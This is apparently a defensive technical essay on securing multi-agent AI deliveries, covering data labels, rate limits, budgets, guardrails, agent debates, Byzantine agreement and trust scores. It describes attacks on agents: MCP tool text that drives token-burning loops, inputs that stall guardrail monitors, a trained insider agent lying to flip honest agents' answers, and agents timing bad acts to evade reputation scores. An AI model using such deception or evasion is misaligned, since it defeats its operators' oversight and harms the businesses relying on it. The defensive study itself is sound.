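The benchmark separates direct disclosure to the wrong agent from cumulative disclosure, where a new fact reveals something in combination with earlier ones. It also counts onward disclosure, where a fact reaches a permitted agent and then one that shouldn't have it. Without protection, an average run had 15.84 improper deliveries, and compromised agents saw 2.90 distinct facts they shouldn't have. Onward disclosure was the largest category, so checking only the first recipient misses much of the improper disclosure.

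### Named fields and labels

The simplest defence is to send only named fields. For a booking, the company might list the collection point, the delivery address, the time window, the number of pallets and the temperature range. Ordinary code copies these five values from the order database into the message. The buying agent's model doesn't write the message, so nobody can get it to add the name of the medicine.

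A fixed list isn't enough when the courier's agent asks an unexpected question and the buying agent has to write an answer. The company then needs information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and restricts where the data can go. *SPA* (2026) describes the two classical kinds of label. A confidentiality label limits who may receive the data, and an integrity label limits which actions the data may influence.

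*APPA* (2026) combines them in a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust. The company's software assigns the labels according to where each item came from and how sensitive it is:

```text
customer's address:  R = {company, courier},  t = high
rival's price:       R = {company, rival},    t = high
courier's note:      R = {company, courier},  t = low
```

When the buying agent writes something based on two labelled items, the software computes a new label:

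(R1, t1) ∧ (R2, t2) = (R1 ∩ R2, min(t1, t2)).

The result keeps only the readers allowed to see both sources and takes the lower of the two trust levels. A summary of all three items above therefore gets the label ({company}, low).

The software checks this label at every exit, including messages, tool calls and writes to shared memory. It blocks the summary from the courier's agent because the courier isn't in R. If the payment tool accepts only high-trust input, the same check keeps the summary out of that tool too, which limits what a manipulative note can do. A system called FIDES works similarly, keeping one pair for everything the planning agent has read and checking each tool call against it.

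The checks have to run outside the agent's own model. Shim and colleagues built FlowSeal, which labels each sensitive record with its owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. A separate language model compares the proposed text with the protected records without seeing the conversation, so an outsider can't use the conversation to influence its decision. FlowSeal isn't designed to stop prompt injection.

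Before releasing a fact, Wu and colleagues' software also uses the planned workflow to check every agent the fact could reach. The stricter version withholds the fact if any of them shouldn't have it. The other version releases the fact but removes it from messages at the last permitted agent.

Both versions need a known plan and control over the messages between agents. The company does not control the messages the courier firm sends to its subcontractors, so it should assume that anything it sends the courier may also reach the subcontractors.

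### When the wording changes

Software that recognises private data by its wording will miss most leaks. In a test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, searches for exact markers and standard formats such as card numbers found only 18% of leaks. Agents often rephrased a fact, for instance by describing a patient's diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code.

*Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (2026) calls the loss of labels through rewording "semantic laundering". If T(x) is the set of restrictions on a text x and φ is a rewording, laundering occurs when T(φ(x)) is a proper subset of T(x). In the paper's example, a sentence about fixing a critical bug in the confidential Project Titan becomes, after two rewordings, "Improved login security", which a keyword search would no longer flag. The example illustrates the definition imperfectly, because the rewording also removed most of the secret.

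Warnings that a claim is unverified can disappear in the same way. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) measured how often ordinary summaries lost them. Five summarisers lost the warning in 10% to 13% of cases, and memory compressors running on five small models lost it in 36% to 90%. The note "courier says its bank has changed, not confirmed" could become "courier's bank has changed" without an attack.

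The company can avoid these losses by storing labels separately from the text and applying them to everything an agent writes after reading labelled data. But because a model blends its inputs, this also restricts harmless text. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that this rule flags every report based on a web page, whether or not anything sensitive passed into the report.

Over time, the restrictions spread to more of an agent's work, which researchers call label creep. By the afternoon, the buying agent may have read rivals' prices and several medical orders, and the software would block every message the agent tried to send to a courier.

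*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated label creep without language models. Label creep fell when agents were directly linked, when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and when the work was spread over more agents. With more agents, though, the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents.

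No arrangement stopped the creep completely, partly because the simulation had no way to remove a label. In practice, the company could start each delivery with an empty context and keep medical orders in a separate agent. Ordinary code could then release one value from a fixed list, such as "2 to 8 °C", without attaching the restrictions that apply to the full order.

### When harmless answers add up

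The courier's agent might ask one week whether a parcel needs cooling, another week whether the driver must hand it over in person, and later whether the order repeats every month. Each question has a plausible purpose, but together the answers suggest that the customer takes a medicine regularly, even though the buying agent never named one.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this risk as arising when some combination of at least two pieces of information supports a sensitive conclusion that no single piece supports. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the user's manager that the user may be looking for a job.

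Across 1,000 such tasks and six models, the agents completed 98.0% and revealed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%, even with no attacker present. Privacy instructions in the prompt helped only slightly. But the researchers designed each task to require exactly the pieces that supported the conclusion, so the result doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

A company can reduce the risk by recording what each counterpart has already received and checking new answers against that record. Wu and colleagues' software does this within a workflow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes another system, GAAP, that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. If the company kept a separate record for each delivery, it would miss questions spread over several weeks, so it needs a single record for its whole relationship with the courier. That record still can't include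 what the courier firm has learned from the driver, the customer or another supplier.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most of these defences also withheld some information that agents needed. The table shows results before and after each defence, except that the FlowSeal row compares task success with that of the best rival defence.

| Defence | Leakage | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Masking unlisted fields, El Yagoubi and colleagues | Internal leakage: 31.5% to 2.4% | Tasks completed: 78.6% to 73.9% |
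| A separate agent for each employee, Gupta and colleagues | Inappropriate facts shared: 24.8% to 9.2% | Correct decisions: 73.7% to 59.3% |
| Privacy filter on a single agent's output, Gupta and colleagues | Inappropriate facts shared: 24.8% to 6% | Needed facts gathered: 97.0% to 77.9% |
| FlowSeal, Shim and colleagues | Items leaked in the shared-document attack: 52.2% to 0.5% | Task success: 72.4%, against 75.9% |
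| Checking the full route, Wu and colleagues | Improper deliveries per run: 15.84 to 0.62 | Questions answered correctly: 81.0% to 77.9% |

The studies used different tasks and measures, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. A defence's effect on accuracy can also depend heavily on the models involved. Wu and colleagues' result comes from agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.6 Luna judging each disclosure. When Haiku did both jobs, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.2%. The judge also used about 144,500 extra tokens per run, which would be expensive for a €180 delivery.

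El Yagoubi and colleagues found that masking mostly hurt tasks where agents legitimately needed to share data. Masking should do little harm to ordinary deliveries, because the company knows in advance which five fields a booking requires. It is harder when a customer uses a wheelchair and can't come down because the lift is broken. The driver needs to know that she can't come to the door, but not her diagnosis, and a fixed list may have no field for either.

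The buying agent could ask her, or a member of staff, what it may tell the courier. Staab and colleagues found that an agent allowed to ask when it was uncertain could complete more authorised tasks, but people then had more decisions to make. If the courier's agent has turned adversarial, it can add to those decisions by asking for an exception on every delivery.

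## Flooding and runaway cost, and rate limiting

Every exception the courier's agent requests uses some of the company's resources, even if the company refuses it, because the buying agent has to read the request, call its model and perhaps look up the order. Ten thousand such requests could keep the buying agent from arranging any other delivery, even though each has the right format, comes from a known sender and asks for something the courier is allowed to request.

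A courier's agent that has turned adversarial can also overload the company's system with far fewer messages than a plain flood takes. It can send requests that need a lot of computation to process, or requests that make the company's own agents send many more. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a sender can make in a given time, works well against a plain flood. The other two attacks call for limits on the total computation a request can trigger.

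### The token bucket

The token bucket is a standard way to limit a sender's rate. Each sender has a bucket that holds at most b tokens, which here are only counters. The bucket starts full and refills at r tokens per second. Each request uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses the request or makes it wait.

```text
tokens = min(b, tokens + r × seconds since the last request)

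if tokens >= 1:  tokens = tokens - 1, and accept the request
otherwise:       refuse or delay the request
```

In any period of t seconds, a sender can use up to b tokens already in the bucket and up to rt tokens added during the period, so it can make at most b + rt requests. With b = 20 and r = 1 per second, it can make at most 20 + 60 = 80 requests in a minute.

A simpler rule of 60 requests per calendar minute would let a sender make 120 requests in two seconds, with 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next. The token bucket would allow at most 22 in that time.

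The company can also require more tokens for requests that cost more to process. A status update might use one token, and a question that needs a model call might use ten.

### When one request causes many more

Suppose the courier's agent reports 80 delays in a minute, which is just within its limit. Each report leads the buying agent to make five calls, for example to look up the order and ask other couriers for prices. Each of those calls leads to five more. The 80 reports cause 400 calls at the first level and 80 × 5 × 5 = 2,000 at the second. In general, if each request or call triggers k more calls, n requests cause n × k^d calls at level d.

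The company's own agents made those 2,000 calls, so a limit on each sender counts them against the buying agent and its helpers, not the courier's agent. If the buying agent's limit is high, the flood gets through, but if it is low, the buying agent uses up its allowance on the courier's reports and can't book deliveries with anyone else.

The company can avoid this by counting every call against the task that caused it. Its software must copy the A2A task identifier into every later call, including calls over MCP. If delivery T-4471 has a limit of 50 calls, the first report uses 31 of them (the report itself, five calls and 25 more), and the second reaches the limit partway through. All the agents must share one count of remaining calls, and the software must check and reduce it in one indivisible step, as with the shared €1,000 budget.

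A limit on each task isn't enough, because the courier may have 30 deliveries open at once. The company also needs a combined limit for the courier across all its tasks.

### A tool that keeps asking for another call

A malicious tool can cause a long chain of calls without sending any requests itself. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, modified ordinary MCP servers by changing only the text that a model reads, such as descriptions and progress messages. When an agent calls the altered tool, the server returns a progress message instead of an answer, with an instruction to call again and include a long piece of filler text. If the agent shortens the filler, the server returns an instruction to correct it. After a set number of rounds, the server returns the correct answer. An automated search improved the wording of these messages.

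The researchers tested the attack on six models and two sets of tool-use tasks. They measured output in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write and that providers bill for. The attack raised average output per query from 87–1,298 tokens to 57,255–90,298. The largest increase was 658-fold, for a model that had averaged 87 tokens. Energy use rose by a factor of about 100 to 560, and other work on the same machines ran at roughly half its normal speed.

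In 76% to 96% of queries, the attack succeeded and the agents still completed the user's task, so a user who looked only at the answers would rarely have noticed anything. Three monitors that examined the agents' behaviour each flagged less than 3% of the attacks. Two of them were built to recognise unsafe content, and a request for filler text isn't unsafe in that sense.

Limits on text tokens and tool calls capped the cost of the attack but didn't stop it, and it still used as much of the allowance as it could. Capping the cost may be all a company needs. If a lookup normally takes a few hundred tokens, a cap of 5,000 leaves plenty of room and cuts a 60,000-token attack by more than 90%. The tests used a simulator, simple tasks with one tool, and models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems.

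The courier's agent could try something similar over A2A by repeatedly pausing a delivery to ask for more input, and each question would look like progress.

### Paying for the same text again

Long exchanges are expensive partly because many agents send their earlier history to the model with every call. The company then pays for an old tool result each time the model reads it again. A denial-of-wallet attack exploits this to run up the victim's bill. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over N calls, where P is the length of the first input and T is the length of each tool result:

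```text
total input = N × P + (N × (N - 1) / 2) × T
```

If P is 2,000 tokens and T is 1,000, 10 calls use 65,000 input tokens, 20 calls use 230,000 and 40 calls use 860,000. Doubling the calls from 20 to 40 nearly quadruples the input.

In 243 runs across six model families, total input reached 14,293 times the input of the first call. Honest sessions also grow, with median ratios between 1 and 55 depending on the model. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive of nine honest sessions. If the courier's agent could cause a $3.40 session with each of 300 deliveries, the company would lose about $1,000. A few false invoices might bring in more than that, so the delays are probably a greater danger to this company than the bill.

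Shortening the history reduces the cost but may remove information the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping old tool results in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short lists of facts extracted by ordinary code. Keeping them in full cost 21% to 36% more than the alternatives. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents with the lists solved 10 of 12 with one provider and 11 of 12 with another. Agents whose old results had been deleted solved 2 of 12 with each.

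### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops further calls once a measurement passes a threshold. Zhang and colleagues used four measurements: the length of the input, its growth from one call to the next, the number of tool calls, and the total cost. They applied these to the whole session because an attacker can spread a loop over several tools and keep each tool's count low.

The growth check usually fired first, and at its middle setting it wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 honest runs. Together, the four checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at three levels of strictness. These attacks were replayed, so the attacker couldn't respond to the defence. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

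A breaker that adds up past spending acts only after the money is spent. With a threshold of $0.10, one attack designed to avoid the growth check reached $0.105 before the breaker stopped it. The extra half cent is trivial, but if 50 agents are each making a call when the total passes the threshold, the company pays for all 50 calls.

### Reserving a budget before each call

The company can avoid overshooting by setting aside the largest possible cost of a call before making it. Suppose the buying agent has 10,000 text tokens left for a delivery. Its next call has 3,000 tokens of input, and the provider will cut the answer off at 2,000, so the software reserves 5,000. The call actually uses 3,400. The software records that amount as spent and returns the other 1,600, which leaves 6,600. If the next call could need 7,000, the software refuses it before the company pays anything. At every moment,

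budget = spent + reserved + free.

As long as no call can cost more than its reservation, spending can't exceed the budget, however many agents share it.

In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build a larger system around this rule. Trusted software divides a job into fixed steps and gives each step one budget, based on what honest runs needed. A step opens only after the software confirms in the business's own records that the steps it depends on are complete. An agent gets no new budget by retrying, restarting or changing its name. If it loops or repeats the same error too often, the software freezes the step. An interrupted step can resume only by drawing on a separate recovery budget, which the whole job shares and which cannot be refilled.

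The table shows the strongest version of each of three attacks on agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack or these controls, a task used an average of 179,400 text tokens.

| Attack | Tokens without controls | Tokens with controls | Saving | Effect of controls on task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 points lower |
| Unwanted text that stays in the history | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% to 43% |
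| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% to 48% |

The controls saved few tokens against false errors, partly because the attack was weak and added only about 39,000 tokens. Even so, they prevented less than a third of that increase, compared with about 96% of the increase from an oversized result. A huge tool result is easy to recognise and refuse, but an agent that retries after an error looks much like one working normally.

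Across the three attacks, agents completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery fund and 21% to 31% without it. When there was no attack, the controls left overall success at 76% and raised token use by only 0.2%.

The design suits deliveries because they have fixed steps, such as booking, collection, delivery and payment, that the company can check in its records. It would be harder to apply to open-ended work such as research, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

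### Attacks that stay within the limits

A patient attacker can keep its rate just below the limit. The bucket that allows 80 requests in a minute allows 20 + 86,400 = 86,420 in a day, while an honest courier with ten deliveries might send 50 messages. The company can add a second bucket with a small daily allowance and require each request to pass both. A slow attack may never cause the sudden rise in a courier's rate that can be a warning sign.

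Zhang and colleagues tested an attack designed to start small and grow while staying below any limit it met. Only 5 of its 14 priced sessions passed $0.10, compared with 14 of 16 for the most direct attack. The gradual attack's median session still cost $0.083, more than three times as much as the most expensive honest session. In *OTora*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) likewise report that budgets, relevance filters and monitoring don't fully stop attacks that give an agent needlessly hard problems to think about, especially slow ones.

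If the company gives each identity its own bucket, an attacker can send more requests by registering more identities. If the courier firm registers 20 agents, for example, together they can send 1,600 requests in a minute. The company should put one shared limit on the courier firm and everyone who works under its contract. It can also set a small shared limit for senders it doesn't know yet, although one hostile newcomer could then use up the allowance of the honest ones.

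Rate limits do not stop a single harmful request. One false notice of a new bank account uses one rate-limit token, just like an honest status update. The company has to stop it with the checks on the message and payment rights. Rate limits do, however, reduce how much an agent can do before a revocation takes effect.

### Honest work that gets cut off

Honest work can look like an attack. If a storm closes a motorway, the courier's agent may need to report 60 delays at once. A bucket with b = 20 accepts 20 of them immediately. If the software queues the other 40, the last report waits 40 seconds, which does little harm. If it discards them, 40 customers may wait at home without knowing that their deliveries are delayed.

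Fixed limits inside a task can do more damage. When Zhang and colleagues allowed at most five tool-using turns in a row, the limit interrupted all 60 of their honest workflows, which took 8 to 12 steps. They then tried releasing more money as the agent made progress. The agent started with $0.10 and could get up to $0.16 after ordinary code, rather than the agent itself, had confirmed certain milestones. It completed 22 of 24 tasks this way, compared with 13 under a fixed limit of $0.10.

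The comparison is biased towards the flexible budget, because the agent with that budget could also spend more in total. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have worked nearly as well, but it would have let an attacker spend the full amount without achieving anything. For the company, a signed collection note could release the next part of a delivery's budget. If warehouse staff sign the note, the courier's agent can't produce one by sending more messages.

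### When the checking service is overloaded

Many companies have a language model, often called a guardrail, review each action before an agent carries it out. The guardrail has to read some of the same outside text as the agent, and the agent can't continue until the guardrail answers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that text resembling a guardrail's own safety checklist can make it write an analysis 13 to 63 times the normal length, across eight models.

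The damage spreads when several agents share a guardrail. In one test, a supervising agent gave work to four others that took turns using the same guardrail. Hostile text in one agent's work reduced the system's overall output by 23.3% and made the other agents wait 113 to 146 seconds. The longest single check took more than 12 minutes, or 148 times as long as normal. The average delay was about ten times normal for text that arrived through tools and eight times normal for messages between agents.

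A stronger guardrail model may not help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that better reasoning leads to longer analyses, but their evidence is mixed. When they attacked a guardrail for web browsing, GPT-4o mini took about 28 times as long as normal, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 took only about 7 times as long.

A time limit ends the wait, but the software then has to handle an action that nobody has reviewed. The researchers tested this on ten online shopping tasks with a 30-second limit.

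| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, unreviewed actions go ahead | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, unreviewed actions are blocked | 3 of 10 | 34 |

Ten tasks are too few to read much into the difference between five and six. The agent's actions during the tasks are more informative. When the software let unreviewed actions go ahead, the agent filled in payment details and submitted an order even though 10 of the guardrail's checks had timed out. When the software blocked unreviewed actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions.

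Zhou, Wang and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins either way. That holds if a company uses a single rule for every action, but it can set different rules for different actions. Blocking an action costs about as much as the delay, while letting it through has an expected cost of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If holding a €180 payment for a day costs €2 in staff time, holding it is cheaper whenever the chance of fraud is above about 1.1% (2 ÷ 180). The company should assume a higher chance of fraud than usual during an overload, since whoever wants the payment to go through may have caused the overload.

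Payments, changes to bank details and messages containing customer data should therefore wait for a person when the guardrail doesn't respond. The buying agent can still look up an order or record a reported delay, because staff can easily correct a wrong entry. Checks in ordinary code, such as the comparison with the quote, should keep running in both cases because they don't depend on the guardrail.

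The company can also make an overload less likely by limiting the length of each analysis and giving each courier its own share of the guardrail's capacity, so that one courier's messages can't delay everyone else's. For a payment, the guardrail needs the amount, the account number and the quote, but not the courier's note. Leaving the note out removes the text the attack depends on, but also hides from the guardrail any remark that might have explained an unusual bill.

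## Noticing that an agent has turned

Suppose the courier's agent lies about delivering two pallets that are still in the courier's depot, and attaches a bill for €180. Its report passes every check on format, values, rights and volume, because the message is well formed, the bill matches the quote, the token is valid and the agent is well within its rate limit.

The company will probably hear about this lie when the customer complains. It also needs to know whether the lie was a one-off or the courier's agent has turned adversarial, because that affects how it should treat the agent's next message. It could ask other agents to judge what the courier's agent says, or count how often that agent has been wrong. Both methods can fail against an agent that plans around them.

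### One liar among four agents

Some systems let several agents discuss a question and then vote, in the hope that they will correct each other's mistakes. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how much damage one dishonest member can do. Four agents answered multiple-choice exam questions over three rounds. In each round they gave an answer with a short argument, and they could change their answers after reading what the others had written. When one agent was a trained insider, the accuracy of the three honest agents fell from 68.9% to 25.4%.

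The insider ran on a smaller model than the agents it misled. The researchers built an imitation of the honest agents from logs of past debates and trained the insider by having it practise its arguments on the imitation. During a real debate, the insider drafted several arguments, used the imitation to predict their effect, and sent the most promising one. Without the training and the predictions, the same model reduced accuracy only to 61.0%.

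In one debate, agents had to say what a Python program returns for the sum of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The insider wrote that 1+2+3+4=12, claimed to have confirmed the result and announced a consensus. An honest agent that had correctly answered 10 then agreed with the insider's calculation and switched to 12.

The researchers also had a language model read each finished debate and either name the dishonest agent or declare all four honest. It identified the insider in 13.0% of debates and accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no insider. The model can recognise some manipulation, since it caught an older, less persuasive trained persuader in 58.7% of debates.

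The group was easier to sway than many real ones would be. One of the three honest agents was told to be extremely suggestible, and all three ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. In a second experiment, where agents tried to agree on a number, the insider cut the share of games that ended in agreement from 46% to 14%. The attack failed when the honest agents ran on another model, Gemma-3-12B, and also when the insider could talk to only one of the other agents.

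An earlier study by the same group, *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. In the number game with GPT-4o agents, a trained insider lowered the rate of agreement from 95% to 83%, and an insider that was only told to cause trouble lowered it to 86%. The trained insider chose a number and put it into a fixed sentence, whereas the one in the newer study wrote its own messages, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

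The company can keep the courier's agent out of any discussion of the courier's bills, and can have each of its own agents record a judgement before reading the others' views. Even then, the buying agent has read the courier's explanation and may repeat it to the others in good faith.

### What Byzantine agreement guarantees

Computer scientists have studied groups with dishonest members since long before language models. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), describe generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be his. With ordinary messages, this is possible only if the number of generals n and the number of traitors f satisfy

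n ≥ 3f + 1.

Three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 says the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which because he receives the same messages in both cases. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat has to retreat. So if the commander is the traitor and gives them different orders, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats.

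Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant has two true reports and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and compare the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

Signatures make the problem easier because a traitor cannot misreport a signed order. In a note on *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980), which he wrote with Pease and Shostak, Lamport writes that 2f + 1 processors are then enough to tolerate f faulty ones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982) shows that loyal generals can agree on a signed order despite any number of traitors.

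The group in Ju and colleagues' debates had four agents, one of them a liar, which exactly meets the stricter bound. It still failed because a persuasive message can change an honest language model's answer, whereas Lamport and colleagues assume that a loyal general carries out his algorithm correctly whatever the traitors tell him. The experiment's final vote didn't count the insider's answer, so all the damage came through honest agents that had changed theirs.

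An honest agent that repeats a lie has the same effect on the vote as a traitor. If the insider persuades one honest agent, the group has two faulty members and would need seven agents to meet the bound. If it persuades two, the group would need ten. Adding agents also gives the insider more agents to persuade, and in the number game the attack still worked with eight honest agents.

The bound also concerns agreement, not truth. Lamport and colleagues want to prevent a few traitors from causing a bad plan, but they don't try to define what makes a plan bad. If the company's agents all believe that the pallets arrived, they will agree to pay the bill even if the pallets never arrived.

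Ju and colleagues tried three defences based on this research, which respectively filter out extreme answers, unreliable messages and agents with low confidence. These raised accuracy under attack from 25.4% to between 32.3% and 46.1%. Training the honest agents to resist the insider restored accuracy to 68.8%. For each debate with an insider, the researchers generated several replies from an honest agent and trained the model to prefer those that kept the answer the agent had given when there was no insider.

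The training rewarded an agent for keeping its answer whether or not the answer was right. In the tests, accuracy without an attack still rose slightly, to 71.3%. But every agent had the same exam question, and none had information the others lacked. A buying agent with this training might also resist a true report that a road has closed. The researchers also did not retrain the insider against the new defence, so 68.8% may be the best case.

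### A score built from past conduct

The company could instead judge the courier's agent by its record. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) proposed a way to do this for online trade, and many later trust scores use the same mathematics.

Suppose each act by the agent is good with an unknown probability θ. Before the company has any evidence, it treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This is the distribution Beta(1, 1). In general, Beta(α, β) has a density proportional to

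θ^(α−1) × (1−θ)^(β−1).

A good act has probability θ, so Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ and raises α by 1. A bad act multiplies it by 1−θ and raises β by 1. After g good acts and b bad ones, the distribution is Beta(1+g, 1+b), and its mean serves as the trust score:

```text
score = α / (α + β) = (1 + g) / (2 + g + b)
```

A new agent scores 0.5, and an agent with 50 good acts and no bad ones scores 51/52, or about 0.98. An agent with 100 good acts and 100 bad ones scores the same 0.5 as a new agent, although the company knows far more about it. Both counts are therefore worth keeping along with the score.

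ElSalamouny (2009) points out that this model treats θ as fixed for all time. An agent that turns adversarial violates that assumption, and its earlier good acts slow the fall in its score. Suppose the company stops dealing with any agent whose score drops below 0.3. After 50 good acts and b bad ones, the score is 51/(52 + b), so the agent can commit 118 bad acts before the next one takes it below 0.3. After 300 good acts, it can commit 701.

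One remedy is to forget old evidence gradually. If the company multiplies both counts by 0.95 before adding each new act, about 24 bad acts in a row are enough to bring the score below 0.3, however long the agent's clean record was. But the company also forgets bad acts. After 50 further acts, a bad act has only 8% of its original weight.

### Making bad conduct count for more

The company can also give bad acts more weight. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, use this approach against agents that behave well until a trigger appears. Their update rule is

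```text
good act:  α = α + ω
bad act:   β = β + ω × Ψ
```

Here ω gives more weight to acts in critical tasks, and Ψ is the penalty for bad conduct. With ω = 1, a score of 51/(52 + Ψb) drops below 0.3 when Ψb exceeds 118.

A heavy penalty also hurts honest agents, because any check sometimes mistakes a good act for a bad one. If this happens in a share q of an honest agent's acts, its score settles near

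(1−q) / ((1−q) + qΨ).

The table shows both effects, with q = 1%.

| Penalty Ψ | Bad acts needed to fall below 0.3 after 50 good ones | Long-run score of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 12 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.50 |

New agents are especially vulnerable to a heavy penalty. Starting from Beta(1, 1) with Ψ = 100, one false accusation during an agent's first 43 acts pushes its score below 0.3. If 1% of honest acts draw a false accusation, about 35% of honest newcomers would fall below 0.3 this way (1 − 0.99^43). Li and colleagues say only that Ψ is much greater than 1, so readers can't tell where their system lies in this table.

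In DynaTrust, every agent starts with a trust score of 1. A small model screens each instruction that one agent sends another and lets clearly harmless ones through. The rest go to a jury of agents with relevant roles and high trust scores. Each juror votes on whether the instruction is harmful and states its confidence. The vote counts in proportion to the juror's trust score times that confidence. The verdict updates the sender's score. If the score falls below 0.3, the software disconnects the agent and starts a clean copy.

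Tests of the system used programming tasks, four agent frameworks and five models. Some of the coding agents worked normally until a trigger appeared, then sent harmful instructions or code. The tests included five ordinary tasks for each trigger. For comparison, a "Zero-Trust" version removed an agent as soon as it failed one check.

| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged | Ordinary tasks completed |
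|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 85.4% |
| Zero-Trust | 94.8% | 15.3% | 66.5% |
| DynaTrust without the score history | 80.2% | 6.6% | Not reported |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 2.2% | 84.9% |

The figures for DynaTrust without the score history are averages over the 20 combinations of framework and model. They are the best evidence here that an agent's record helps, because that version kept the screening model and the jury. DynaTrust's rate of false flags ranged from 1.3% to 3.9% across the combinations.

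The attacks were probably easier to recognise than a false invoice, because the researchers adapted them from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. The jury is also a weak point, because an agent that has turned adversarial but still has a high trust score can sit on it and claim to be certain. With a trust score of 0.98 and a stated confidence of 1, its vote has a weight of 0.98. That is enough to outvote two honest jurors who each have a trust score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5, since their combined weight is 0.90. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a group of malicious jurors could defeat the system, but under this weighting one may be enough in a close case.

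### Alternating good and bad conduct

An agent that knows about the score can mix bad acts with enough good ones to stay above the 0.3 threshold. If a bad act counts Ψ times as much as a good one, and the agent does g good acts for each bad one, its score settles near g/(g + Ψ). To stay above the threshold, g must be more than about 0.43Ψ. With Ψ = 10, five good acts for each bad one are enough, and with Ψ = 100, the agent needs 43. With no extra penalty (Ψ = 1), it can cheat twice for every honest act.

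Li and colleagues tested an agent that mixed 20 attacks into 100 turns of work. Its score fell sharply at turns 7 and 34 but partly recovered each time. The agent wasn't removed until turn 69, when its score dropped to 0.226. The jury could still block individual attacks before then, but a company that relied on the score alone would have accepted the agent's messages for 68 turns.

Good acts may cost the attacker nothing. The courier firm profits from every honest delivery, so the five honest deliveries that provide cover for each false one also earn it money. The company also counts any lie it fails to notice as a good act. If it catches only half of the false deliveries, then with Ψ = 10 the courier needs only two honest deliveries for each false one. On average, each group of three deliveries adds 2.5 to α and 5 to β, for a score of about 0.33.

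The courier firm might also escape a bad record by registering a new agent. Under Beta(1, 1), the new agent starts at 0.5, which is above the threshold, and in DynaTrust it starts at 1. As with rate limits, the company should therefore attach the record to the firm that signed the contract, although a determined fraudster can also set up a new firm.

### Betrayal on the largest bill

A courier firm that saves its fraud for one very large bill doesn't need to alternate between honest and fraudulent billing. Even a heavy penalty lowers its trust score only after the money has gone. The danger is greater if the company lets trusted couriers submit larger bills without checks, because a good record then increases the amount they can steal.

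The company can estimate how much it is safe to leave unchecked by comparing the gain from fraud with the profit from honest trade. Let m be the courier's profit on a delivery and δ the chance that each delivery is followed by another. The expected number of further deliveries is

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1−δ),

so the future trade is worth V = mδ/(1−δ) to the courier firm. Let E be the company's exposure, the most the courier could take before the company notices and ends the relationship. If the courier cares only about money, fraud pays when E is greater than V. The company should therefore keep

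E ≤ mδ / (1−δ).

Suppose the courier again makes €20 on each delivery, and the company checks its payments against evidence from customers once a month, after 25 bills. The courier could cheat on all 25 before anyone notices, so the safe unchecked amount on each bill is V/25.

| Expected further deliveries | Value of future trade, V | Safe unchecked amount per bill |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | €6,000 | €240 |
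| 99 | €1,980 | €79 |
| 9 | €180 | €7 |

A token that allows €200 for a €180 delivery lets the courier pad each bill by €20, or €500 over a month of 25 deliveries. This is within the cap for a courier that expects 99 more deliveries, but not for one that expects nine. If the company has no independent evidence that the pallets arrived, it could lose the whole €200 on each bill, or €5,000 a month. It can lower that figure by checking deliveries weekly.

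The cap leaves out the risk of a lawsuit or of losing other customers, so it includes some margin for safety. But the company has to guess the courier's profit and how long the courier expects the relationship to last, and it may not know that the courier firm is about to close, so low guesses are safer.

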